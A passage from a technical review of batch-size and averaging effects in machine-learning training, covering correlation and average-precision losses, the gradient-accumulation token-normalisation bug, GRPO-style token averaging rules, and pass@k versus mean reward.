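The bias has almost gone, but a cosine of 0.43 means that single steps still point far from the correct direction, because four examples give a noisy sample. The test may also overstate how well the running estimates work. If each of the 4,096 batches updated them, they had much longer to converge for each model than real training would allow.

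A second synthetic test trained models from start to finish on data so noisy that the best possible concordance correlation was about 0.32. With batches of two, models trained with the corrected losses reached about 0.27, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss needed batches of 16 to reach 0.29.

For real data, Yan and colleagues took existing systems that trained on a batch correlation and replaced only that part of the loss. One system predicts viewers' ratings of video quality, and another predicts how pleasant an emotion in a video is. The ± figures are standard deviations.

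| Task and metric | Batch size | Ordinary loss | Running averages | B2P-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality, Pearson | 2 | 0.865 ± 0.028 | 0.895 ± 0.024 | 0.887 ± 0.024 |
| | 8 | 0.881 ± 0.033 | 0.895 ± 0.026 | 0.906 ± 0.025 |
| Emotion, concordance | 4 | 0.437 ± 0.036 | 0.460 ± 0.035 | 0.467 ± 0.025 |
| | 20 | 0.606 ± 0.041 | 0.613 ± 0.035 | 0.615 ± 0.026 |

The spreads overlap in every row, so no single comparison is convincing. But the direction of the difference is consistent, including on a third task, predicting gene activity from tissue images, where B2P-U raised the correlation from 0.615 to 0.660 with a spread of about 0.09. If the methods shared the same data splits, comparing them run by run would be a fairer test than comparing their overall spreads.

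The gain on video quality at a batch size of 2 is hard to interpret. The Pearson correlation computed over two videos has no usable gradient, so the original system presumably learned from its other losses or from a stabilising constant in the formula. The rise from 0.865 to 0.895 may therefore come from having a working correlation loss at all, rather than from correcting a biased one.

The emotion results suggest that bias causes only a small part of the problem with small batches. Correcting the loss at a batch size of 4 added at most 0.030, whereas increasing the batch size to 20 with the ordinary loss added 0.169. The learning rate was the same at every batch size, which could account for some of the remaining difference.

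### Average precision

Average precision scores a ranked list. At each positive, it takes the precision of the list down to that point, and then averages these values over the $n_+$ positives:

$$AP=\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i\ \text{positive}}\frac{\text{positives ranked at or above } i}{\text{items ranked at or above } i}.$$

It covers every threshold at once, whereas Peng and colleagues trained for F1 at a single threshold.

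Suppose one batch contains a positive with a score of 0.9 and a negative with 0.6, and another contains a positive with 0.5 and a negative with 0.2. The positive ranks first in each batch, so each has an average precision of 1. In the combined list, the negative with 0.6 ranks above the positive with 0.5, and the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Random batches would also give the wrong answer on average, since the mean over the four possible batches of one positive and one negative is 0.875.

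AUC, the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, is 0.75 for the combined list and also averages 0.75 over the four batches. Like average precision, it compares examples with each other, but it is a plain average over pairs, so small batches estimate it without bias. Average precision is biased in small batches because of its ratios.

Average precision can be much higher on a small batch than on the large collection it is drawn from. Suppose only one of 1,000 images matches a query, and 10 others rank above it. Average precision over the full collection is then 1/11, or about 0.09. A batch with the matching image and 31 random others will usually contain none of those 10, and its expected average precision is 0.86. With 511 others, it is still 0.18.

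Ramzi, Thome and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Decomposable Average Precision for Image Retrieval*, derived the largest possible size of this gap when every batch is in perfect order, for systems that search for pictures similar to a query. The gap is largest when every score in a batch is lower than every score in the previous batch. With ten such batches of one positive and nine negatives each, the full list would have an average precision of 0.21, compared with 1 for each batch.

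Their remedy adds a loss that pushes the query's similarity to matching images above 0.9 and to non-matching images below 0.6. Because the two limits are the same in every batch, scores from different batches become comparable. The table gives test results with batches of 64, using a version of average precision (in percent) computed only from the top of each list.

| | Birds | Products | Wildlife |
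|---|---|---|---|
| Images in the data set | 11,788 | 120,053 | 461,939 |
| Average-precision loss alone | 24.6 | 55.3 | 21.3 |
| With the added loss | 25.3 | 56.5 | 25.1 |

The added loss helped most on the wildlife photographs, where a batch is the smallest fraction of the data, and its relative gain grew on all three collections as the batches shrank. Both patterns fit the idea that the added loss narrows the gap. With batches of 32, it raised the wildlife score from 17.1 to 20.4, a slightly smaller gain than doubling the batch size gave. But the added loss is also a standard way to train such systems, so part of the gain may come from combining two useful losses. Ramzi, Audebert and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of Rank Losses for Image Retrieval*, extended the approach to other ranking metrics, including one for images that match a query to different degrees.

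### Running estimates for rankings

The running averages for correlation are a case of a more general method. Wang, Fang and Liu (2014), in *Stochastic Compositional Gradient Descent*, considered objectives of the form $f(\mathbb E[g])$, a nonlinear function of an average. A batch gives a noisy value of $g$, and the average of $f$ over noisy values generally differs from $f$ of the average. Their algorithm therefore keeps a running estimate $u$ of the inner average and uses it in the gradient:

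$$u\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,u+\beta\,g_{\text{batch}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla g_{\text{batch}}\,\nabla f(u).$$

The model's step size $\eta$ has to shrink faster than $\beta$ so that the estimate can track the model as it changes. The basic scheme goes back to Ermoliev's early work, but Wang, Fang and Liu gave what they believe are its first convergence rates.

Those rates are slower than the rates for ordinary losses. On convex problems, the guaranteed error after $k$ samples shrinks like $k^{-1/4}$, or like $k^{-2/7}$ for smooth problems with an accelerated version. For an ordinary average, it shrinks like $k^{-1/2}$. Cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many samples for an average, but 10,000 times as many for a function of an average, or about 3,200 times as many in the smooth, accelerated case. These are worst-case guarantees, and convergence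 may be faster in practice.

Average precision contains a ratio of two averages for each positive example. SOAP (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2021, *Stochastic Optimization of Areas Under Precision-Recall Curves with Provable Convergence*) therefore stores two running estimates per positive, one of how many positives rank at or above it and one of how many items in total do, using a smooth surrogate for the counts. Each step draws a few positives and some other examples, updates the estimates for those positives, and uses them to compute the gradient. Qi and colleagues gave the first proof of convergence for average precision. The proof guarantees that the gradient of the surrogate objective becomes small, which can happen at a model that is far from the best.

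Their tests include SmoothAP, which targets average precision within each batch and keeps no running estimates.

| Test average precision | Cross-entropy | SmoothAP | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.716 ± 0.006 | 0.737 ± 0.009 | 0.763 ± 0.001 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.595 ± 0.003 | 0.607 ± 0.014 | 0.625 ± 0.005 |
| Skin cancer photographs | 0.070 ± 0.003 | 0.198 ± 0.053 | 0.262 ± 0.041 |
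| Molecules that inhibit HIV | 0.277 ± 0.010 | 0.269 ± 0.001 | 0.349 ± 0.008 |

The running estimates probably explain SOAP's advantage over SmoothAP. Although the two methods use different surrogates, SOAP scored 0.765 and 0.627 on the two CIFAR sets with a sigmoid, the same kind of curve SmoothAP uses. SOAP's results also barely changed with the batch size. The comparison puts SmoothAP at a disadvantage, since a batch could contain as few as two positives.

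SOAP did not always score highest when positives were less rare. On one set of molecules with only 0.2% positives, it scored 0.335 with one network but 0.049 and 0.024 with two others, so the 0.335 is hard to trust.

The stored numbers go out of date between draws. *Momentum Accelerates the Convergence of Stochastic AUPRC Maximization* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adjusting every stored number at every step and averaging the gradient over recent steps. The number of steps needed to reduce the size of the gradient to $\epsilon$ then grows like $1/\epsilon^4$, compared with $1/\epsilon^5$ in SOAP's guarantee, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of steps by 16 instead of 32. An earlier method without running estimates needed batches whose size grew like $1/\epsilon^2$.

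*Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Stochastic Optimization* (Wang and Yang, 2022) extended the theory to a wider family of ranking losses, and *Optimal Momentum Methods for Stochastic Multilevel Compositional Optimization* (2026) covers objectives with several nested averages. Two other papers apply running estimates to practical problems. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) uses them to train rankings under a fairness requirement, and *OneShot* (2026) uses the 2014 scheme to keep items evenly spread across a large search index.

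### What each remedy costs

Larger batches need no new method, but they use a lot of memory. In the video-quality system, going from 2 to 8 videos per batch raised memory use from 25 to 76 gigabytes and the time per step from 3.2 to 11.1 seconds. With batches of 8, the ordinary loss scored 0.881, below the 0.895 that running averages reached with batches of 2, although the spreads overlap. If a batch doesn't fit in memory, the program has to compute the loss in one pass, then repeat much of the work in a second pass to get the gradients.

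Another option is to store the network's outputs for earlier examples and compare each new batch with them. These outputs come from earlier versions of the network, so they are useful only while it changes slowly. Ramzi and colleagues tested such a method with 60,000 stored images. On the product photographs, each pass took 6 minutes, compared with 2 for their own method, and the score was lower (54.9 against 56.5). On the wildlife photographs, the store held only about 17% of the training images, each pass took 34 minutes instead of 12, and the score was 18.5 against 25.1.

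Running estimates are the remedy that adds the least memory and running time when there are few quantities to track. Correlation requires tracking three, which takes no measurable extra memory, and even B2P-U adds less than 1% to the running time. Training a classifier for average precision requires tracking two per positive example, or 96 numbers for a drug-discovery data set with 48 positives.

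Storing these numbers works much less well for image retrieval, because each query has its own ranking and so needs two numbers for each matching image. The wildlife training set contains at least 20 million matching pairs. If a batch of 64 held four images of each of 16 species, a given pair would come up only about once in 20 passes over the data. The network would have changed a lot by then, so the pair's stored numbers would be out of date. For retrieval on that scale, adding a loss that keeps scores comparable between batches seems better.

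## Averaging over tokens in language-model training

A language model predicts text one token at a time, and its loss is a plain average over tokens. Widely used training software computed this average wrongly for years because it did not account for differences in text length, even though the loss is separable and small batches should therefore cause no trouble. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the texts, so their lengths depend on the model, which makes choosing an average much harder.

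### The gradient-accumulation fault

Engineers often want a batch that is too large for a graphics processor's memory. With gradient accumulation, the program splits the batch into parts, computes the gradient of each part in turn, adds the gradients and updates the model once. The update should be the same as if the whole batch had fitted in memory.

Many programs computed the mean loss per token within each part of a batch and then averaged the means. Together AI's *Gradient Accumulation & Token Normalization* illustrates the same error with one device that holds 900 tokens and another that holds 100. If their mean losses are 2 and 4, the total loss is 1,800 + 400 = 2,200 over 1,000 tokens, so the correct mean is 2.2, but the average of the two means is 3.0. In that average, each token on the first device has a weight of 1/1,800 and each token on the second has a weight of 1/200, which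 is nine times as much.

This is the familiar difference between a pooled and an averaged score, with the token count as the denominator.

Daniel and Michael (2024), who run the fine-tuning software maker Unsloth, publicised the fault in *Bugs in LLM Training* on 15 October 2024. They credit Zhaofeng with finding it in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. On 16 October, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed that the company's popular Transformers library had the fault too.

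To measure the effect, Daniel and Michael kept 16 texts per update and varied the number of parts they were split into. The training loss was always higher with more parts. When they removed the division by token count, all the curves coincided, so the main cause was the denominator, not rounding errors. They also trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and compared its weights with those from an unsplit batch. The distance between the two sets rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of parts grew, and the corrected program reduced it by more than a factor of ten.

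Neither measurement shows how much worse the trained models were. A higher reported loss may only be a different average of the same token losses, and a distance between weights is hard to interpret without knowing how large the weights are. A week later, danielhanchen (2024) reported on Reddit a "significant penalty" in an experiment on Wikipedia text and said the fault was much worse than he had first thought. But the evidence is mainly losses and weights, rather than scores on tasks people use the models for.

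Daniel and Michael also prove that splitting a batch always raises the loss if every text has the same total loss regardless of length, so that shorter texts have a higher mean loss. Without that assumption, splitting can raise or lower the loss. If the long part in the example had a mean loss of 4 and the short part had 2, the correct mean would be 3.8, but the average of the two means would still be 3.0. The measured losses probably rose because the first tokens of a text are the hardest to predict, which gives short texts a higher mean loss.

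### The fix and what remains

The corrected program sums the losses of all the tokens and divides once by the total number of tokens across the parts. It has to load every part before it starts so that it can count the tokens. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), by a member of the Transformers team, tested this on a model with 135 million parameters, using batches of eight texts processed whole or in two parts of four. The loss curves were close but not identical before the fix, and agreed to about five decimal places after it.

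The same fault arises when several processors share a batch, since each one has only its own token count. Sharing the counts takes extra communication. The article recommends it for exact results, but describes the results without it as already extremely close. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, *Gradient accumulation*, the software supplies the token count to the loss function, but if a custom loss doesn't use it, the software goes back to dividing by the number of parts.

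This error is easy to fix because, as with recall, the denominators depend only on the data. It also disappears when every part has the same number of tokens, as in pretraining on text cut into equal blocks. It matters most in fine-tuning, where texts vary in length and often only the answer's tokens count towards the loss.

A small error remains after the fix because the program still divides by the number of tokens in the current batch, which gives a token slightly more weight in a batch of short texts than in a batch of long ones. This is an ordinary gap between batch and population, and it shrinks as batches grow. Dividing every batch by the same constant would remove it.

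### Equal weight per text

In a discussion of the announcement, copied on NHacker Next's *Bugs in LLM Training*, one commenter called the old behaviour "a feature, not a bug" because it weighted every example equally, whereas the fix weights every token equally. Another replied that the fixed version maximises the probability of the data, while the old one arbitrarily raises some probabilities to powers above one and others to powers below one. In the example with 900 and 100 tokens, those powers are 0.56 for the long part and 5 for the short one. Daniel Han added that an unsplit batch had always weighted tokens equally, so a split batch should too.

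Equal weight per example is reasonable if short answers matter as much as long ones. Fireworks AI, which sells model training, averages over tokens for ordinary fine-tuning but gives every pair equal weight when a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The old software, however, weighted texts equally only if each part contained a single text. With four texts in a part, a short text's weight depended on which texts it was grouped with. An engineer who wants equal weights can divide each text's loss by its own length, so that the result doesn't depend on how much memory the processor has.

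### Three ways to average in GRPO

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced in 2024. For each prompt, such as a maths problem, the model writes a group of $G$ responses, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it in a response with a negative one. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, because the program checks only the final answer.

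If $k$ of the $G$ responses are right, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}} .$$

When few responses are right, each right one has a large advantage. The advantages of the right responses add up to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, and those of the wrong ones add up to the negative of that.

The program then has to combine the tokens' contributions. Let $g_{i,t}$ be the contribution of token $t$ in response $i$, which is roughly the advantage times the gradient of the token's log-probability, and let $T_i$ be the number of tokens in the response. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out three rules:

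$$\underbrace{\frac1G\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t} g_{i,t}}_{\text{per response}}\qquad
\underbrace{\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} g_{i,t}}_{\text{over tokens}}\qquad
\underbrace{\frac1G\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t} g_{i,t}}_{\text{fixed length}}$$

Standard GRPO averages within each response and then over responses. DAPO, a 2025 variant, averages over all the tokens together. Dr. GRPO, also from 2025, divides by a constant $L$, usually the longest response allowed. Lambert works out the weights for two responses of 4 and 7 tokens, both with an advantage of 2 and with $L=7$:

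| Weight of each token | 4-token response | 7-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Per response | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Over tokens | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Fixed length | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Lambert warns that gradient accumulation can change this balance. For instance, if each part of a batch contains only one response, averaging over the tokens in each part and then over the parts is the same as averaging per response, so a developer who selects DAPO's rule gets GRPO's instead. With a fixed length, splitting the batch makes no difference.

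The usual goal of this training is a high average reward over responses, which is a separable metric. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens, and the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\mathbb E\Big[A_i\sum_{t}\nabla\log \pi(\text{token } t)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a token. Nothing in this formula divides by the length of the response. Of the three rules, only the fixed-length one keeps this form, apart from a constant factor. (Dr. GRPO also drops the standard deviation from the advantage, because it affects how much each prompt counts.)

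### How the averages reward length

GRPO's standard rule divides each response's contribution by its length $T_i$, so it trains the model as if the reward for a response were its advantage divided by its length, $A_i/T_i$. If half of the responses in a group are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.010 | +0.001 |
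| Wrong answer | −0.010 | −0.001 |

The best response is now a short right answer and the worst is a short wrong one, so a model that can't solve a problem does better by writing a long wrong answer. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) credits Dr. GRPO with finding and removing the bias that lengthens responses.

The two incentives oppose each other, so the average length may not change much. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the bias as mild in GRPO for this reason, but severe in a later variant called GSPO. GSPO leaves a whole response out of an update if its probability has changed too much since the model wrote it. With the usual settings, this removes more wrong responses than right ones, so the incentive to shorten right answers dominates. In one experiment, the same vision-language model's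 responses grew longer when it was trained with GRPO and shorter when it was trained with GSPO, with everything else unchanged. Both methods divide by length, so the division alone does not determine whether responses grow or shrink.

Averaging over tokens removes these incentives but creates an imbalance between right and wrong answers. If four right answers have 500 tokens each and four wrong ones have 1,500 each, the wrong answers contain 6,000 of the 8,000 tokens and so have three quarters of the weight. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Balanced Aggregation* that, in general, the weights of the right and wrong answers are proportional to their average lengths. In practice, wrong answers tend to be longer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured a large difference in length in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* and found that the longer wrong answers dominated the gradient.

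Both teams call this imbalance a bias, but the fixed-length rule has it too within a group, because it also gives every token the same weight. The gradient of the expected reward has it as well, since a longer response has more token probabilities to adjust. Measured against that gradient, the per-response rule is the biased one. The imbalance could still do harm by making individual updates noisier or less stable, and experiments are needed to tell whether it does.

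The response lengths here depend on the model's own output, as the denominator of precision does, so the weights change as the model changes. If wrong answers grow longer, token averaging gives them more weight and reduces their probability more strongly. Per-response averaging instead reduces the penalty on each of their tokens, so the model is less discouraged from making them even longer. Any correction therefore has to use the lengths of the current responses.

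The incentives can also depend on the task. *Falcon Perception-HD* (Chaybouti, Dahou et al., 2026) trains a model to list every object in a crowded picture. A good response can exceed 30,000 tokens, while a less complete one may be a tenth as long. The team chose fixed-length averaging, arguing that the per-response rule would discourage the model from listing more objects. The rule does have that effect among responses with above-average rewards. But an incomplete list will often have a below-average reward, and dividing by its short length increases its penalty, which encourages longer lists. Finding out which effect is stronger would require a direct comparison.

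### Balanced aggregation

Huang and colleagues proposed a compromise. Their method averages over tokens separately among the right responses and among the wrong ones, and then combines the two averages according to the number of responses in each set:

$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\sum_t g_{i,t}\;+\;\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\sum_t g_{i,t},$$

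where $N_{\text{right}}$ and $N_{\text{wrong}}$ are the total numbers of tokens in the two sets. In the example with 500 and 1,500 tokens, each side has half of the weight, so a token in a right answer counts three times as much as one in a wrong answer. Two right answers of different lengths still have the same weight per token, so the method doesn't favour short right answers over long ones.

*Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* reaches the same balance by subtracting the mean reward over tokens instead of over responses. A quarter of the tokens in the example belong to right answers, so the mean is 0.25. The differences are +0.75 for right answers and −0.25 for wrong ones, again a ratio of three to one. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two methods give the same relative weights within a group and differ only in how much each group counts.

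That paper's scores are weak evidence about the effect of averaging. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, its method averaged 50.0% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 47.0% for DAPO and 45.3% for GRPO. But the method also changes the sampling of responses and the limits on updates, and DAPO differs from GRPO in more than how it averages.

Huang and colleagues changed only the averaging rule. They trained two models for 500 steps, with 16 responses per prompt, on two collections of maths problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. The table gives mean accuracy, in percent, on five maths benchmarks and one coding benchmark, at its peak during training and at the last step.

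| Model and training data | Peak: per response | Peak: over tokens | Peak: balanced | Last: per response | Last: over tokens | Last: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 | 36.0 | 36.3 | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 | 35.4 | 34.2 | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

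Peak accuracy hardly differs between the rules, averaging 41.9 over the four rows for the per-response rule, 42.1 for token averaging and 42.2 for the balanced rule. At the last step, the averages are 39.3, 38.4 and 40.2, in the same order, so the main benefit of balancing is a smaller drop in accuracy late in training. Huang and colleagues also report scores that count a problem as solved if any of eight responses is right. Overall, the balanced rule comes first in 10 of the 16 comparisons.

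This evidence is modest. The scores have no error bars, and accuracy fluctuates enough late in training that stopping at a different step could change the ranking. Comparing peak accuracy is also flawed, because taking each run's highest test score favours runs that fluctuate more.

Huang and colleagues plot the training loss of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which stays far above zero with token averaging and close to zero with the other two rules, and present this as confirmation that the imbalance distorts training. But when the token probabilities have not yet changed since sampling, the loss is the negative of the weighted average of the advantages. With four right answers of 500 tokens and four wrong ones of 1,500, that is +0.5 for token averaging and exactly zero for the other two rules. The plot is therefore evidence that wrong answers are longer, but not that the model learns less.

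### Base models and instruction-tuned models

In an earlier comparison, the better rule depended on the starting model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on easy and hard maths problems and tested them on six maths benchmarks. One was the base model, trained only to predict text, and the other had been trained further to follow instructions and reason. Averaging over tokens helped the base model learn faster and reach higher peak accuracy, especially on hard problems. The other version usually learned faster and finished with higher accuracy when averaging was per response. The team suggests that an instruction-tuned model already reasons reliably, so equalising the weight of its tokens is unnecessary or even harmful.

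Huang and colleagues report a similar split but attribute it to response lengths. Token averaging did better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and per-response averaging did better on Qwen3-1.7B, an instruction-tuned model. By their explanation, the responses of Qwen2.5-Math-7B varied more in length, so weighting long and short responses equally distorted training more. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger length gap between right and wrong answers, which is the condition under which token averaging is most unbalanced.

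Both explanations fit these results, because instruction tuning also changes response length. Training the base and tuned versions of one model while recording the lengths of their right and wrong answers would help to distinguish the two explanations. The split is also less clear in Huang and colleagues' scores than in their description. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, token averaging scores higher than the per-response rule in six of eight comparisons, but on Qwen3-1.7B each rule scores higher in four.

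### Removing the division by length

In February 2026, Liu, Yin and colleagues proposed LUSPO, which multiplies each response's term in GSPO by the response's length. This cancels the division by length, so every token has the same weight, as in Dr. GRPO. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Starting model | Tests | GRPO | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Four maths benchmarks | | 37.3 | 41.3 |
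| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Two years of the AIME maths competition | | 68.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Six benchmarks with images | 44.0 | 43.6 | 45.6 |

LUSPO's gains over GSPO on text are large, but the average response also grew, from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for the first model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for the second. Longer reasoning often improves accuracy on hard maths problems, and the team attributes the gains partly to the model having more room to explore in longer responses. Testing both methods with the same token limit would show how much of the gain remains. The text experiments also leave out GRPO, the more common method, so they can't show whether LUSPO improves on it.

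The experiment with images includes GRPO, and LUSPO leads it by only 1.6 points on average. Most of this comes from a 7.2-point lead on one benchmark, LogicVista. Without it, the lead is 0.4 points, and GRPO scores higher on two of the remaining five benchmarks. LUSPO's advantage over GSPO looks firmer. When the team added harder maths problems to the training data, GSPO's responses no longer became shorter, yet LUSPO still scored higher on all six benchmarks and averaged 45.9 against GSPO's 43.6.

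These results are hard to reconcile with the other two comparisons. LUSPO gives long wrong answers the same extra weight that token averaging does, and Huang and colleagues blame that weight for unstable training. LUSPO also did very well on an instruction-tuned model, for which the 2025 study favored the per-response rule. The different starting algorithms may explain the conflict. GSPO already discards more wrong answers than right ones, so extra weight on the remaining wrong answers could restore balance there but create an imbalance in DAPO.

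None of the three comparisons tests balanced aggregation against the fixed-length rule within the same method. That test would be useful because the fixed-length rule follows the expected reward most closely, while the balanced rule introduces some bias but is meant to make training more stable. Lambert says that the best rule depends on the training setup, and that developers often prefer whichever keeps training most stable.

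## Pass@k and mean reward

Regardless of how they average over tokens, developers usually use reinforcement learning on checkable problems to raise the mean reward, which is the share of attempts that are correct. Many benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems. The scores can rank two models in opposite orders, even though neither is a ratio of sums.

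If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. Over $N$ problems,

$$\text{mean reward}=\frac1N\sum_i p_i,\qquad \text{pass@}k=\frac1N\sum_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

The two are equal when $k=1$, so researchers call the mean reward pass@1. Suppose a test has two problems.

| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Mean reward | Pass@8 |
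|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.963 |

Extra attempts don't help model A, which always solves problem 1 and never solves problem 2. Model B fails all eight attempts only 1.7% of the time on problem 1 and 5.8% of the time on problem 2. With just two attempts, model B's average pass@k is already 0.575, compared with 0.5 for model A.

The right score again depends on the task. A programmer with good unit tests can generate eight programs and keep one that passes. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) argues that people also retry a prompt until they find a good answer, so a reward for single attempts doesn't match how they use a model. But pass@1 is the right score if nobody can tell which attempt is correct. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, add that limits on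 time and cost often allow only one attempt.

### Diminishing returns on each problem

Pass@k is separable over problems, because it averages one number per problem, but not over attempts, because a second correct attempt at the same problem adds nothing. Raising a problem's success rate from 0 to 0.1 therefore adds 57 percentage points to its pass@8, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.3 points, even though the mean reward rises equally in both cases. Pass@k is a concave function of each problem's success rate, so progress on rarely solved problems raises it most.

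A strict Simpson's reversal is impossible here, because every problem has the same weight for every model and $1-(1-p)^k$ never falls as $p$ rises. The two scores can disagree only if each model does better than the other on some problems, as in the example.

Differentiating $1-(1-p)^k$ shows how the trade-off enters training:

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k=\frac1N\sum_i k(1-p_i)^{k-1}\,\nabla p_i .$$

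The gradient of the mean reward is the same sum with every weight equal to 1. For pass@k with $k=8$, the weight is 8 for a problem with a success rate near zero, 3.8 at 10%, 1 at about 26%, 0.06 at 50% and less than a millionth at 90%.

The weights are never negative, so on any single problem the two gradients point the same way. Barakat and colleagues attribute the conflict to summing the gradients over problems, which share the model's parameters. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard problem from 10% to 11% but lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 88%. Averaged over the two problems, the reward falls by 0.5 percentage points, while pass@8 rises by 1.8 points.

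They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 on maths problems in five runs. On 500 other problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients went from +0.03 to −0.25, so the two objectives increasingly conflicted. However, the fall in pass@1 is measured against the starting model. Without a comparison run trained on mean reward, we can't tell how much of the fall came from the choice of objective.

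### Training for pass@k directly

A program doesn't know a problem's true success rate and has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, inserting 2/16 into the formula gives a pass@8 of 0.66. This estimate is too low on average because of the curve in the formula. The standard remedy is to compute the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain a success. With $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, that share is

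$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

or 0.77 in the example. It is unbiased, but requires at least $k$ attempts per problem.

A simple way to train for pass@k is to give every attempt in a group the best reward in that group. *RSPO* (2025) calls the drawback "hitchhiking", because training then reinforces wrong attempts that happen to share a group with a right one. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, avoid this by crediting an attempt only with what it adds to its group's best reward, averaged over all groups of $k$. With 16 attempts and $k=8$, a single correct attempt has a credit of 0.5. Two correct attempts have 0.27 each, four have 0.06 each, and ten or more have none, so the program stops reinforcing a problem that the model already solves reliably. (*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with the first proposal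 to train language models for pass@k.)

The table compares this method with ordinary training, using average test scores in percent over three runs.

| Model and task | Pass@1, trained for pass@1 | Pass@1, trained for pass@8 | Pass@8, trained for pass@1 | Pass@8, trained for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, maths | 22.2 | 20.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, maths | 51.2 | 48.6 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
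| Gemma2-9B, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | 55.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | 71.1 | 76.8 |

Each objective gives the better result on its own score in all four rows, but small differences in these scores are uncertain. Each extra attempt must add less to pass@k than the one before, yet after ordinary training the Llama coding score rises by 0.07 points from one attempt to two and by 1.77 from two to four, so the scores for different $k$ probably come from separate samples or checkpoints.

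The trade-off disappeared on a harder task, the easy puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Training for pass@8 raised even pass@1 to 26.7% for Gemma and 29.7% for Llama, compared with 2.0% and 3.3% from ordinary training. While every success rate is near zero, all the weights are near 8 and the two objectives differ only in scale. The benefit therefore probably begins once the model can solve a few puzzles, which ordinary training keeps reinforcing. Walder and Karkhanis also tried training for pass@8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to pass@1, which improved pass@k for every larger $k$ they tested without lowering pass@1.

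Another option avoids choosing $k$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises the average of $\log p_i$, whose gradient gives each problem a weight of $1/p_i$. Since

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\cdot k(1-p)^{k-1}=\frac1p,$$

this objective combines the gradients of pass@k for all $k$, and ordinary training keeps only the first term. A problem with a 1% success rate has 100 times the weight of one that the model always solves.

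### Does training on mean reward narrow what a model can solve?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models usually solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores on 821 Omni-MATH test problems over the course of GRPO training.

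| Training steps | 0 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 (%) | 10.2 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| Pass@256 (%) | 69.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 63.9 |

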